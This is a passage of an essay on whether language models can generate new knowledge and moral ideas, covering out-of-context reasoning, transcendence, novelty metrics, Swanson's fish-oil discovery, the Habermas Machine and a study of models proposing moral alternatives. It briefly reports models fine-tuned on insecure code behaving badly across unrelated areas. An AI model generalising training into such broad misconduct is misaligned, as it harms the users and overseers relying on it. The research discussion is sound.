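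These tasks test skills that are necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. All the new outputs are of the same type as the training examples, while many real creative tasks require someone to produce a type of thing they have not seen.

### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

A triplet such as "e, g, Y" depends on two examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could reach a conclusion that depended on many examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between five unnamed cities and places at least 2,000 kilometers away. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometers.

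The city's distance from Sydney puts it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually leaves one, which in this case is Paris. No training example named the city or its country. The researchers used 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each city, and repeated the experiment with ten copies of the model.

The models correctly named a numbered city 56 percent of the time on average when asked what it was, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong answers came from neighboring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent.

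GPT-3.5 is not a small model, and OpenAI has not published its original training data. But those data could not have linked the city's number to Paris, because the researchers chose the number at random. The original data supplied the geography that the model needed to recognize Paris and the knowledge of what people eat there. The model therefore made a new inference by combining the researchers' examples with ordinary knowledge.

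Another of their tasks shows that a model can go beyond what its examples strictly imply. Each example reported one flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave that figure a higher probability. The researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. No number of flips proves that a coin has a particular bias, since a fair coin could land heads every time. The training data therefore supported a conclusion about the bias that nobody could have strictly derived from them.

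The models could also infer general rules. After training on pairs such as 19 and 6, they could often state that the rule was to divide by three and round down. This resembles inferring a general rule against opening other people's letters from judgments about a husband and an innkeeper who did so. But the models often failed with more complicated rules. When the researchers mixed two rules without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did badly. GPT-4, a stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

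Later researchers found that models could infer facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained on examples of choosing the riskier of two options could report, when asked, that they were risky.

### How a model can outdo its sources

Training on people's work doesn't limit a model to what the best of those people can do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, report that the chess model reached a rating of 1500 after training on players rated 1000. They distinguish three ways in which this kind of thing can happen:

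| Name | Who has the right answer | What the training data need |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Some of the experts, though all make mistakes | Mistakes that differ from expert to expert |
| Skill selection | Specialists in the subject | Specialists who write mainly about what they know |
| Skill generalization | Nobody | Many examples of facts being joined |

For their tests, Abreu and colleagues took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the network and wrote short paragraphs about it.

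In one experiment on denoising, each of 100 experts was right about only 20 percent of the facts. After training on their paragraphs, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common. The model benefits from this only if it gives its most probable answer each time. When it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability, it did about as well as a single expert.

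This works only if the experts make different mistakes. But people in the same society often make the same moral mistakes. If most writers of a period defended slavery, a model that gave the most common answer would defend it too.

**Selection.** Suppose that a cryptographer answers 90 percent of questions about codes correctly but only 30 percent of questions about law, and that a lawyer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each of them gets 60 percent right. If each writes 80 percent of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture gets 78 percent right in both fields (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If each writes half of the text in both fields, it gets only 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts *a* and *b*, a model that imitates the mixture can beat both only if

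$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\bigr]>0$$

Here *r* is how well an expert does on a question, *g* is the expert's share of what the two have written on it, and the average is over all the test questions. The expert who writes more about a question must, on the whole, answer it better. In the experiment, each expert was right about only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, but with enough experts the model's answers were almost perfect.

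Moral writing may not meet this condition. Before 1975, for example, the women who knew most about sexual harassment had published very little about it.

A model might instead learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, provided that other training examples agree with the reliable sources and contradict the rest. Such examples are often available for questions of fact, but in a moral dispute people disagree about which examples show that a source was right.

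Every answer that denoising or selection produced was already in the training data, since at least one expert had given it. The answers were new only relative to what each expert knew. Selection produces something like a synthesis, because the model combines knowledge that different experts held separately.

**Generalization.** Here the model had to join two facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know where a singer was born, and another might know who founded that town. The question would be who founded the singer's birthplace. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. If *g* is a function that looks up a single fact, the answer is

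$$g\bigl(g(\text{singer},\ \text{birthplace}),\ \text{founder}\bigr)$$

Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 sentences that joined two facts known to the same expert. The model correctly answered 34 percent of test questions that joined facts known to different experts. It could have reached 20 percent by a shortcut, such as always naming the person who most often appears as a founder. Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in various ways raised its score to 37 percent.

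The model answered almost all questions about single facts correctly, so it had nearly every premise it needed, but it still missed about two thirds of the conclusions. Some of Singer's readers likewise had the premises but had not drawn the conclusion.

When the researchers let the model write down the intermediate step, here the town, it answered more than 60 percent of the questions correctly. They point out that this makes the task one of selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half. But nobody had written the full answer, so it was still a new inference.

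Frontier reasoning models, the most advanced models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, routinely take such intermediate steps. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested several of them on a related task that required inferring a hidden structure from the prompt and then using it. Many did much better than models that anyone can download but did not completely solve the task. Models released since early 2026 may do better. The task also tests learning from a prompt, which can differ from learning during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their distance examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it write out its reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the cities.

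### New wording is not a new idea

Other researchers study ordinary writing by models whose training data they can search because the developers have published it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues tested two such model families, OLMo and Pythia, on finishing a story, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects.

They measured originality as the share of short word sequences in an output that never occur in the model's training data. They used sequences of four, five and six words or pieces of words, because nearly all shorter sequences do occur in the data and nearly all longer ones don't. Since gibberish is highly original by this measure, they combined originality *o* with a quality score *q*, both between 0 and 1:

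$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

This average is low if either number is low. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

The best model without instruction training was a version of OLMo with seven billion parameters. On average, its novelty was 8 percent below that of the reference answers for stories, 30 percent for poetry and 39 percent for practical problems. A version further trained on instructions and ratings beat the reference answers on poetry but was still well behind on practical problems. Making a model's choice of words more random raised its novelty at first, but further randomness made the writing so much worse that novelty fell again.

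A high score for originality doesn't show that the writer had a new idea, because a thorough paraphrase also scores high. A new idea can also score low. Suppose nobody in the town has ever written "it is wrong to read the letters of the dead". Every run of four words in that sentence, such as "it is wrong to" and "the letters of the", could still occur somewhere in the town's record. The sentence would then score zero for originality, even if the town had never considered the idea.

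A measure that compares meanings, like the one Davydov and colleagues used, catches many paraphrases but doesn't show where a new meaning came from. Their models' output was further from the training data when they continued a human-written passage than when they wrote without one. Part of the difference may have come from the passage. Similarly, if a model develops an unusual moral idea from a user's prompt, the result may be far from the training data because of what the user wrote.

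Circle Construction avoids both problems because its duplicate rule ignores the names and compares only the underlying patterns. A similar rule for moral arguments would ignore the wording and compare premises and conclusions. Someone would first have to write out each argument's premises, and people could disagree about the unstated ones.

### No answer key for moral claims

In the experiments with invented facts, the researchers had an answer key, but there is no agreed one for moral claims. Nagarajan and colleagues could mark every possible triplet as right or wrong, and Abreu and colleagues had the complete network of facts before they simulated any experts.

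Researchers sometimes use a language model in place of human judges. Padmakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the quality of the writing, and its grades had a correlation of between 0.53 and 0.62 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That may be good enough for lines of poetry. But a program that graded moral claims as most people do would give low marks to any claim that most people reject, and most people at first rejected some important moral ideas.

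Researchers can test a model's moral inferences without settling which moral views are right. They could invent a moral code for a fictional town, scatter its rules and the relevant facts over separate documents, and check whether a model reaches verdicts that none of the documents contains. A verdict would count as correct if it followed from the code, whether or not the code was any good. They can check inferences from real moral premises in the same way. The results on siblings, cities and two-hop questions therefore make it credible that a language model could draw a moral conclusion nobody had drawn, or put together a position whose parts were scattered over many texts. The models also made many mistakes, so someone would need to check each step.

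A general rule inferred from particular cases is harder to check. Infinitely many rules fit any set of number pairs but disagree about other numbers. Treutlein and colleagues knew which rule was right because they had chosen it, and most of their rules were simple. Nobody has chosen the right moral principle in this way, and it may not be simple. Even the judgment about the drowning child fits both Singer's principle and a narrower one. A model could state a rule that fits people's recorded judgments and that nobody had stated before. This rule would be a new premise with some support in the data, but other rules would have the same support.

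Models also sometimes learn a broader lesson than their trainers intended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several examples. After fine-tuning on code with security flaws, models behaved badly in many areas unrelated to code. A model that had learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The training examples fit the broad lesson as well as the narrow one. Researchers could tell that the first broad lesson was bad because they already had moral views about how a model should behave.

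None of these experiments tests whether a model can find a correct moral premise that its training data do not support at all. Nagarajan and colleagues left transformational creativity out of their tasks, and Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills. A researcher who had written every training example could prove that a moral premise was new to the model, but would still need some other reason to think it was right.

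## The Habermas Machine and conclusions that nobody had stated

A conclusion can go unstated for years because nobody has read both of the texts that support it. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that they go unnoticed because researchers in one specialty don't know the work of another. In 1986 Swanson published an example that doctors later tested on patients. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements for groups of people who disagree. It also combines ideas that different people hold separately, but it deals with social and political questions that clinical trials can't settle.

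### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the blood vessels in the fingers tighten in the cold and cut off the flow of blood. *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (Swanson, 1990) describes two sets of medical articles. One showed that dietary fish oil changes the blood and blood vessels, for example by making the blood less thick. The other contained evidence that similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The two sets had no articles in common, nobody had cited them together, and neither suggested giving these patients fish oil.

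Bekhuis describes an early version of the method, which Swanson developed with Neil Smalheiser:

1. Search for the titles of articles about a disease.
2. Search for the titles of articles about a possible treatment.
3. List the terms that occur in both sets of titles, such as the name of a change in the blood.
4. Ask an expert which of these terms suggest a link that nobody has published and that someone could test.

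Swanson's idea about fish oil was both a synthesis and a new inference, but the conclusion did not strictly follow. Fish oil might have changed the blood too little to matter, or had some other effect that made the attacks worse.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a trial in 1988 and published a full account, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, in 1989. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then exposed them to cold water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Fish oil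 did not help patients with secondary Raynaud's, which results from another disease.

In a letter, Swanson cited the 1988 report to support his view that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. The trial was small, and the review *Cold responses and hormonal echoes* still describes the benefit only as possible. Even so, the two literatures gave Swanson good reason to expect a result that nobody had looked for, and the trial then strengthened the case for it.

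Swanson chose the topic himself and, according to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, had Raynaud's syndrome. The same paper says that linking literatures in this way is likely to produce many false leads because science is so broad. A program described in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms they shared, and fish oil came 1,025th. As with AM, much of the credit for the discovery therefore belongs to the person who picked it out.

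### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine deals with the problem of selection by predicting what people will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberated under ideal conditions would come to agree. Their experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most took part in groups of about five, which discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatize the National Health Service. Each question took about 15 minutes:

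1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions. The researchers had fine-tuned it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
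5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. The members privately write critiques of it. The system uses these to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.
7. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others wins, and a further rule deals with cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose there are three members and four candidates, and the model predicts these rankings:

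| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | B | C |
| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

Members 2 and 3 prefer D to A, members 1 and 3 prefer D to B, and members 1 and 2 prefer D to C. D wins every comparison two votes to one, although it is nobody's first choice. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that the groups strongly endorsed.

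### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They chose one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human mediator's 44 percent. The mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no round of critiques.

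The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. When the researchers corrected for length, members still agreed more with the machine's statements. A separate group of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and more logical, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

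Many members also changed their minds. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, where members only read and rated each other's opinions.

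The researchers measured how much weight minority opinions had in the statements. They used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their share, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Yet members moved toward the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and minorities grew in 20 to 26 percent.

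On the same scale, 96 percent of the group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions, so the machine rarely went beyond the most extreme members. But a statement within that range can still take a position that no member held. If some members want to lower the voting age to 16 and the rest want to keep it at 18, a statement could propose 16 for local elections only. That would be new relative to the prompt, but not relative to the public record, since Scotland and Wales already have such a rule. The team published its data, so anyone can compare a statement with the members' opinions to see whether a particular idea came from them or from the model.

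### Replications, critics and successors

Tessler and colleagues replicated their main findings with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions and discussed nine questions. The groups again preferred revised statements and became less divided. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinion about Brexit did not move. No independent team seems to have published a replication with human participants.

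Opinion may have shifted in the same direction across many groups because separate discussions led people to the same answer. But every group used the same machine, so a slant in its statements could also have caused the shift. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the way opinion moved, which makes slant a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a modest effect.

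A different kind of AI help produced a weaker result in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities, sometimes with a language model guiding the conversation. Participants clearly preferred having the model, but it did not significantly increase consensus.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, because Habermas did not say that people should organize deliberation around consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choices of training data, voting rule and target each build in a view of what deliberation is for. If so, the designers supply some of the moral content of a group statement before any member writes anything. Tessler and colleagues reply to concerns like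 Volpe's that a statement need not express a single view, since it can describe a range of opinions and members may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement.

The machine can combine only the views it receives, so its statements also depend on who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report an "AI penalty" from a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, meaning that people are less willing to join a deliberation that uses AI. The views of people who distrust AI may therefore be missing from the statements.

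Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, replaced the members with AI agents. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions on their behalf, proposes group statements and ranks other agents' proposals. The agents keep taking part when their users are away. Users can correct anything an agent has written, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The statements that best represented the agents' opinions tended to be vague, because naming an actor or a deadline loses the support of some agents. A prompt that asked for a specific statement produced the most practical ones, but one judge rated them much less representative than statements from the ordinary prompt. A statement that excludes very little can therefore get broad endorsement more easily, but is unlikely to contain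 a new moral idea.

### A conclusion that every member rejects

Synthesis can also produce a position that nobody in the group would endorse. Suppose that a priest, an innkeeper and a teacher are discussing the historian who reads a dead woman's letters in the town archive. They agree that the historian ought to stop if all three of these premises are true, and otherwise may continue:

1. People can wrong the dead.
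2. Reading private letters without the writer's consent wrongs the writer.
3. Nothing the historian could learn is important enough to justify such a wrong.

| Person | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Ought the historian to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Innkeeper | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Teacher | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, by three votes to none |

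A majority accepts each premise, and together the premises imply that the historian should stop, but all three people think the historian may continue. Political theorists call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. If the group adopts the majority's view on each premise and follows the argument, it reaches a conclusion that every member rejects.

The Habermas Machine would probably not select this conclusion, because its predictions, if accurate, would show all three members ranking it low. A statement allowing the historian to continue would rank much higher, even though the members have incompatible reasons for accepting it. To find the first conclusion, a system would have to collect votes on the premises as well as on finished statements.

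There can be good reason to take such a conclusion seriously. Suppose that each person's judgment about each premise has a probability of 0.7 of being right, and that all the judgments are independent. A majority of three is right if all three people are right or exactly two of them are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

Majority votes on the three premises have a probability of $0.784^3$, or about 0.48, of getting all of them right, compared with $0.7^3$, or about 0.34, for any one member. The improvement comes from averaging out errors, which also let small trained models outdo the experts they learned from.

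These probabilities describe the method before anyone has voted. They do not mean that the conclusion about the historian has a probability of 0.48. Suppose that each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote, and that people recognize true and false premises equally well. After a vote of two to one in its favor, the probability that a premise is true is:

$$\frac{0.7^2\times0.3}{0.7^2\times0.3+0.3^2\times0.7}=0.7$$

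One yes and one no cancel out, leaving the evidence of a single vote. The probability that all three premises are true is again about 0.34, so the members are probably right to reject the conclusion. But before the vote that probability was only 0.125, because the eight possible combinations of true and false premises were equally likely. The votes have made the conclusion nearly three times as likely, although everyone voted in a way that implies it is false. The priest's own combination, with the first two premises true and the third false, has a probability of only about 0.15.

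In a larger group, the same pattern can make the conclusion probable. If nine people each reject one premise, and each premise wins by six votes to three, the probability that all three are true is about 0.80. All nine would then reject a conclusion that their combined judgments support.

This result is a reason to doubt the assumptions. If the judgments were independent and right 70 percent of the time, we would expect about three of the nine people to accept all the true premises. If nobody does, the group may have something else in common. Perhaps each person disliked the conclusion and looked for a premise to reject, in which case their votes are weaker evidence about whether the premises are true.

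People's judgments are also not independent when they have the same source. If all three members learned their views from one schoolbook that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 70 percent of the time too, no more often than one person. If, on each premise, the members are equally likely to all follow the book or to judge separately, the majority is right on each premise 74.2 percent of the time and on all three about 41 percent of the time.

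Low and colleagues found signs of this problem among their AI agents. They measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means nearly the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Opinions from agents run by outside users, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other. Agreement among a majority of such agents may mostly reflect what language models tend to write, so it is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who had thought separately.

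Accuracy matters as much as independence. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 35 percent of the time. A society with a widespread prejudice could be in this position, and adding more voters would then make the result less accurate.

### What agreement is evidence for

When the members of a group endorse a statement from the Habermas Machine, they show at least that they are willing to accept it, but they may not all believe it. Tessler and colleagues note that some may accept it as a fair outcome, or as shared information for later proposals, while keeping their own view.

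Members who do change their view may still have no better justification for the new one. A member would gain a reason if the statement contained a good objection they had overlooked, but not if they moved closer because the wording was pleasant. Without a set of correct answers to compare against, Tessler and colleagues' measurements of agreement can't distinguish these cases. The machine also doesn't check facts, and they warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

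Some puzzles have correct answers, so researchers can use them to compare consensus with accuracy. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used the Wason task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave language models the initial answers from members of 100 human groups and let the models discuss them. The models reached full consensus much more often than the people had. In one comparison, the gap was 34 percentage points for models in chat mode and 44 for models in reasoning mode. But the models' consensus did not track whether the group was right. The result shows that a process can produce agreement without accuracy, but because the models were imitating people, it doesn't show that human groups with a mediator would do the same.

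A trial tested Swanson's hypothesis by measuring how long blood kept flowing in patients' fingers, which did not depend on whether researchers agreed with his argument. For patients with secondary Raynaud's, the result went against the hypothesis. Researchers can test some parts of a group statement in this way, such as a claim that shorter sentences would not increase crime, but not its basic moral claims.

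A defender of group statements can answer that ethics has never had such trials, yet people still have better reasons for some moral views than for others. Many philosophers, following John Rawls, start with considered judgments, which are those people make calmly, knowing the relevant facts, and with no personal stake. They then adjust principles and judgments until they fit together. If people with different upbringings and interests reach judgments separately, and those judgments support each other, chance is a poor explanation. One good explanation is that the judgments are right, just as a detective has reason to believe witnesses who have never met but whose stories match.

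In the voting example, if three independent people are each right 70 percent of the time and all accept a premise that began with a probability of 0.5, its probability rises to about 0.93. If each of them is no better than a coin toss, it stays at 0.5 however many people agree. Coherence can therefore strengthen the evidence that people's moral judgments already provide, but it can't create that evidence. Someone who doubts that moral judgments are any guide to the truth will not be persuaded by agreement among them. This doubt is less of a problem for constructivists, since they tie moral correctness to what people would accept.

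The reply also makes it important when the Habermas Machine collects its evidence. Members write their first opinions in private, before seeing anyone else's, so these opinions are independent apart from whatever the members already had in common. Their later endorsements are not independent, because they have all read the same statement, which the machine selected to win their approval. If five people first wrote similar things about prisons, their agreement is some evidence for what they wrote. It is weaker evidence if they wrote different things and then all endorsed the same paragraph, because the paragraph produced most of the agreement. A group that wanted to know whether a new conclusion was justified, and not only whether its members could accept it, would have to record their judgments about each premise before the machine wrote anything.

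## Language models asked for a moral principle missing from a dilemma

The Habermas Machine works with opinions that people have given it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, instead showed language models a moral conflict between two actions and asked for a third action based on a principle missing from both. Raters scored the models' answers higher for "Moral Novelty" than people's answers.

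### Compromise and reframing

Choi and colleagues collected 307 dilemmas. In 156 of them a person faces the conflict, and GPT-5 wrote these as short stories based on film synopses. In the other 151 an AI system faces it, in settings such as healthcare and education. Each dilemma came with two actions, option A and option B, to which the researchers added two more:

- A compromise alternative keeps at least one main aim from each option and gives a rule for trading them off.
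- A reframed alternative changes the conflict itself. It may introduce a new moral principle, bring in someone whom the options left out, or move the problem to a different institution or period of time.

Each alternative had to describe an action in about 25 words or fewer. The following invented example uses the same format. An AI assistant that handles a hospital's messages notices that a nurse has been taking home unopened medicine that the hospital was about to throw away. She gives it to a neighbor without health insurance.

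| Option | Action | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Report the nurse to her manager | Employees should not take their employer's property |
| B | Say nothing | People should help a neighbor in need |
| Compromise | Warn the nurse privately, and report her only if she takes medicine again | Both, with a rule about when each applies |
| Reframed | Ask the hospital to donate unopened medicine it would otherwise discard to patients who can't afford it | Institutions owe what they don't need to people who need it |

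Compared with the two options, the compromise is a new synthesis and the reframed alternative contains a new moral premise. But a reframed alternative that added only the fact that other patients also need medicine might change the decision without any new moral claim.

Philosophers often reserve the word "dilemma" for a conflict between two duties that nobody could fulfill together. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a logic program to check for such conflicts in scenes from classic novels. If *P* is the situation and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the duties, the program had to confirm that:

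$$P\wedge D_1\ \text{is possible},\qquad P\wedge D_2\ \text{is possible},\qquad P\wedge D_1\wedge D_2\ \text{is impossible}$$

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed, but the outcome depends on how the duties are worded. For example, the assistant can't both report the nurse and keep quiet about her, but it may be able to both protect the hospital's property and help the neighbor. Reframed alternatives often rely on this difference between an action and its aim. Choi and colleagues use "dilemma" loosely and don't assume that A and B are the only possible actions.

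### How people and models scored

Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote both alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas. They had half an hour of training, and the researchers watched them in person or through a shared screen to make sure they did not use AI tools. Thirteen models wrote alternatives for the same dilemmas. Choi and colleagues compared three of the models with the human writers: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

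Two raters marked 100 items against a checklist, answering each question with "yes", "a bit" or "no". Separately, 61 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, compared alternatives two at a time. The results for reframed alternatives were:

| Measure | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Novelty (checklist, 0 to 100) | 66.5 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
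| Possible in the scenario (checklist, 0 to 100) | 76.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Better reframing (comparisons won) | 21.0% | 68.8% | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| More feasible (comparisons won) | 43.0% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 33.8% |
| Preferred overall (comparisons won) | 23.7% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |

One of the feasibility figures is probably a misprint. When four sources are each compared with the other three, their average win rates should add up to 200 percent. The other rows do, apart from rounding, but the feasibility row adds up to 180. Choi and colleagues also write that Qwen did better than GPT-5 on feasibility, which the printed figures contradict. Both problems would disappear if Qwen's rate were 53.8 percent.

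GPT-5 was best at changing the conflict but hardly ahead of people on feasibility. Choi and colleagues call this a trade-off between how well an alternative is structured and how practical it is. It could arise because an alternative that changes more of the situation usually needs more people to cooperate. In the hospital case, the assistant can warn a nurse in one message, while a donation program needs approval from managers, pharmacists and perhaps lawyers.

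Raters also preferred the models' compromises overall, choosing those from each of the three models in about 57 or 58 percent of comparisons and those written by people in 29.3 percent.

### What people and models chose

In another experiment, 25 participants chose among all four actions, and five people judged each dilemma. Fifteen language models chose among the same actions. The added alternatives were the human-written ones for the 164 dilemmas already described. GPT-5 wrote the alternatives for the other 143, and the researchers filtered them.

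People chose one of the added alternatives 60.4 percent of the time when a person had written them and 62.2 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. The models chose one 41.0 percent of the time on average when a person had written them and 82.0 percent when GPT-5 had. GPT-5's own rate rose from 45.1 to 90.2 percent, and the other models' rates rose nearly as much. So GPT-5 recognizing its own writing can't be the whole explanation, though the models may all tend to choose text in a certain style.

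Choi and colleagues warn that the two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. If a third action worked better in the 143 dilemmas, people would probably have chosen it more often too, and they hardly did. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people and models may respond to different features of a dilemma. GPT-5 also wrote alternatives for the other 164 dilemmas, so researchers could settle much of the question by having the models choose again with those in place of the human ones.

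People chose the reframed alternative about a quarter of the time regardless of who wrote it, the rate expected from picking at random among four actions. Yet the people on Prolific clearly preferred GPT-5's reframed alternatives to human ones. The two groups were answering different questions, and a proposal can seem like the most interesting way to look at a conflict without being what most people would do.

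### New compared with options A and B

For Moral Novelty, the raters considered whether an alternative introduced a moral principle or way of deciding that was "not present in Options A or B". The baseline is therefore two short descriptions of actions in the prompt. A rater could give the hospital donation full marks because the principle behind it is absent from both, even though that principle follows easily from Aquinas's view that people owe their surplus to the poor.

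| What the alternative contains | Compared with options A and B | Compared with a large model's training data | Compared with the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle that surplus goods belong to the needy | New | Almost certainly not new | Not new: Aquinas stated it |
| The idea of donating unused medicine | New | Almost certainly not new | Not new: many US states have laws allowing it |
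| The conclusion that this assistant should propose it | New | Perhaps not stated, but easy to derive | Perhaps not stated, but easy to derive |

The assistant's situation may never have appeared in any text, so the last row could count as a new inference. It would be unremarkable, though, because anyone who accepted the principle and knew about the discarded medicine could draw it.

The criterion can also miss real novelty. A rater gives no credit for combining the principles in options A and B, even if the combination leads to a conclusion that nobody has drawn. If option A had summarized the articles on fish oil and option B those on Raynaud's syndrome, Swanson's hypothesis, which combined the two, would have scored badly.

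A high score also partly reflects how well a writer follows instructions. Choi and colleagues' prompt told the models to introduce a principle, way of deciding or point of view "absent from Options A and B", which is almost the same wording the raters later used. The human writers learned the same distinction in training. Some of GPT-5's 24.5-point lead over people may therefore come from following the instructions more closely.

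The 25-word limit is also a problem because it leaves room for an action but hardly any for the reason behind it, so raters often have to supply the principle themselves. One reader of the hospital example might see a duty to give away surplus goods, while another might see only a rule against waste. The writer would have to state the principle before anyone could search for it in older writing.

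In an appendix, Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the values in the alternatives under 16 familiar headings, such as justice, care and privacy. In the dilemmas based on films, protection and justice each accounted for 22.7 percent of the values in GPT-5's reframed alternatives and 20.0 percent in people's. These results don't show that the models kept to old values, because the classifier had to use the 16 headings and had no option for a value that fitted none of them.

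A stricter test would use a model such as OLMo, whose training data researchers can search. They could ask the model to state the principle in a full sentence, search the data for it, and then give it to historians of ethics who know where to look for older versions. This last step is needed because an earlier version may be in print but hard to find, as with some of the Erdős problems.

### The human writers and the raters

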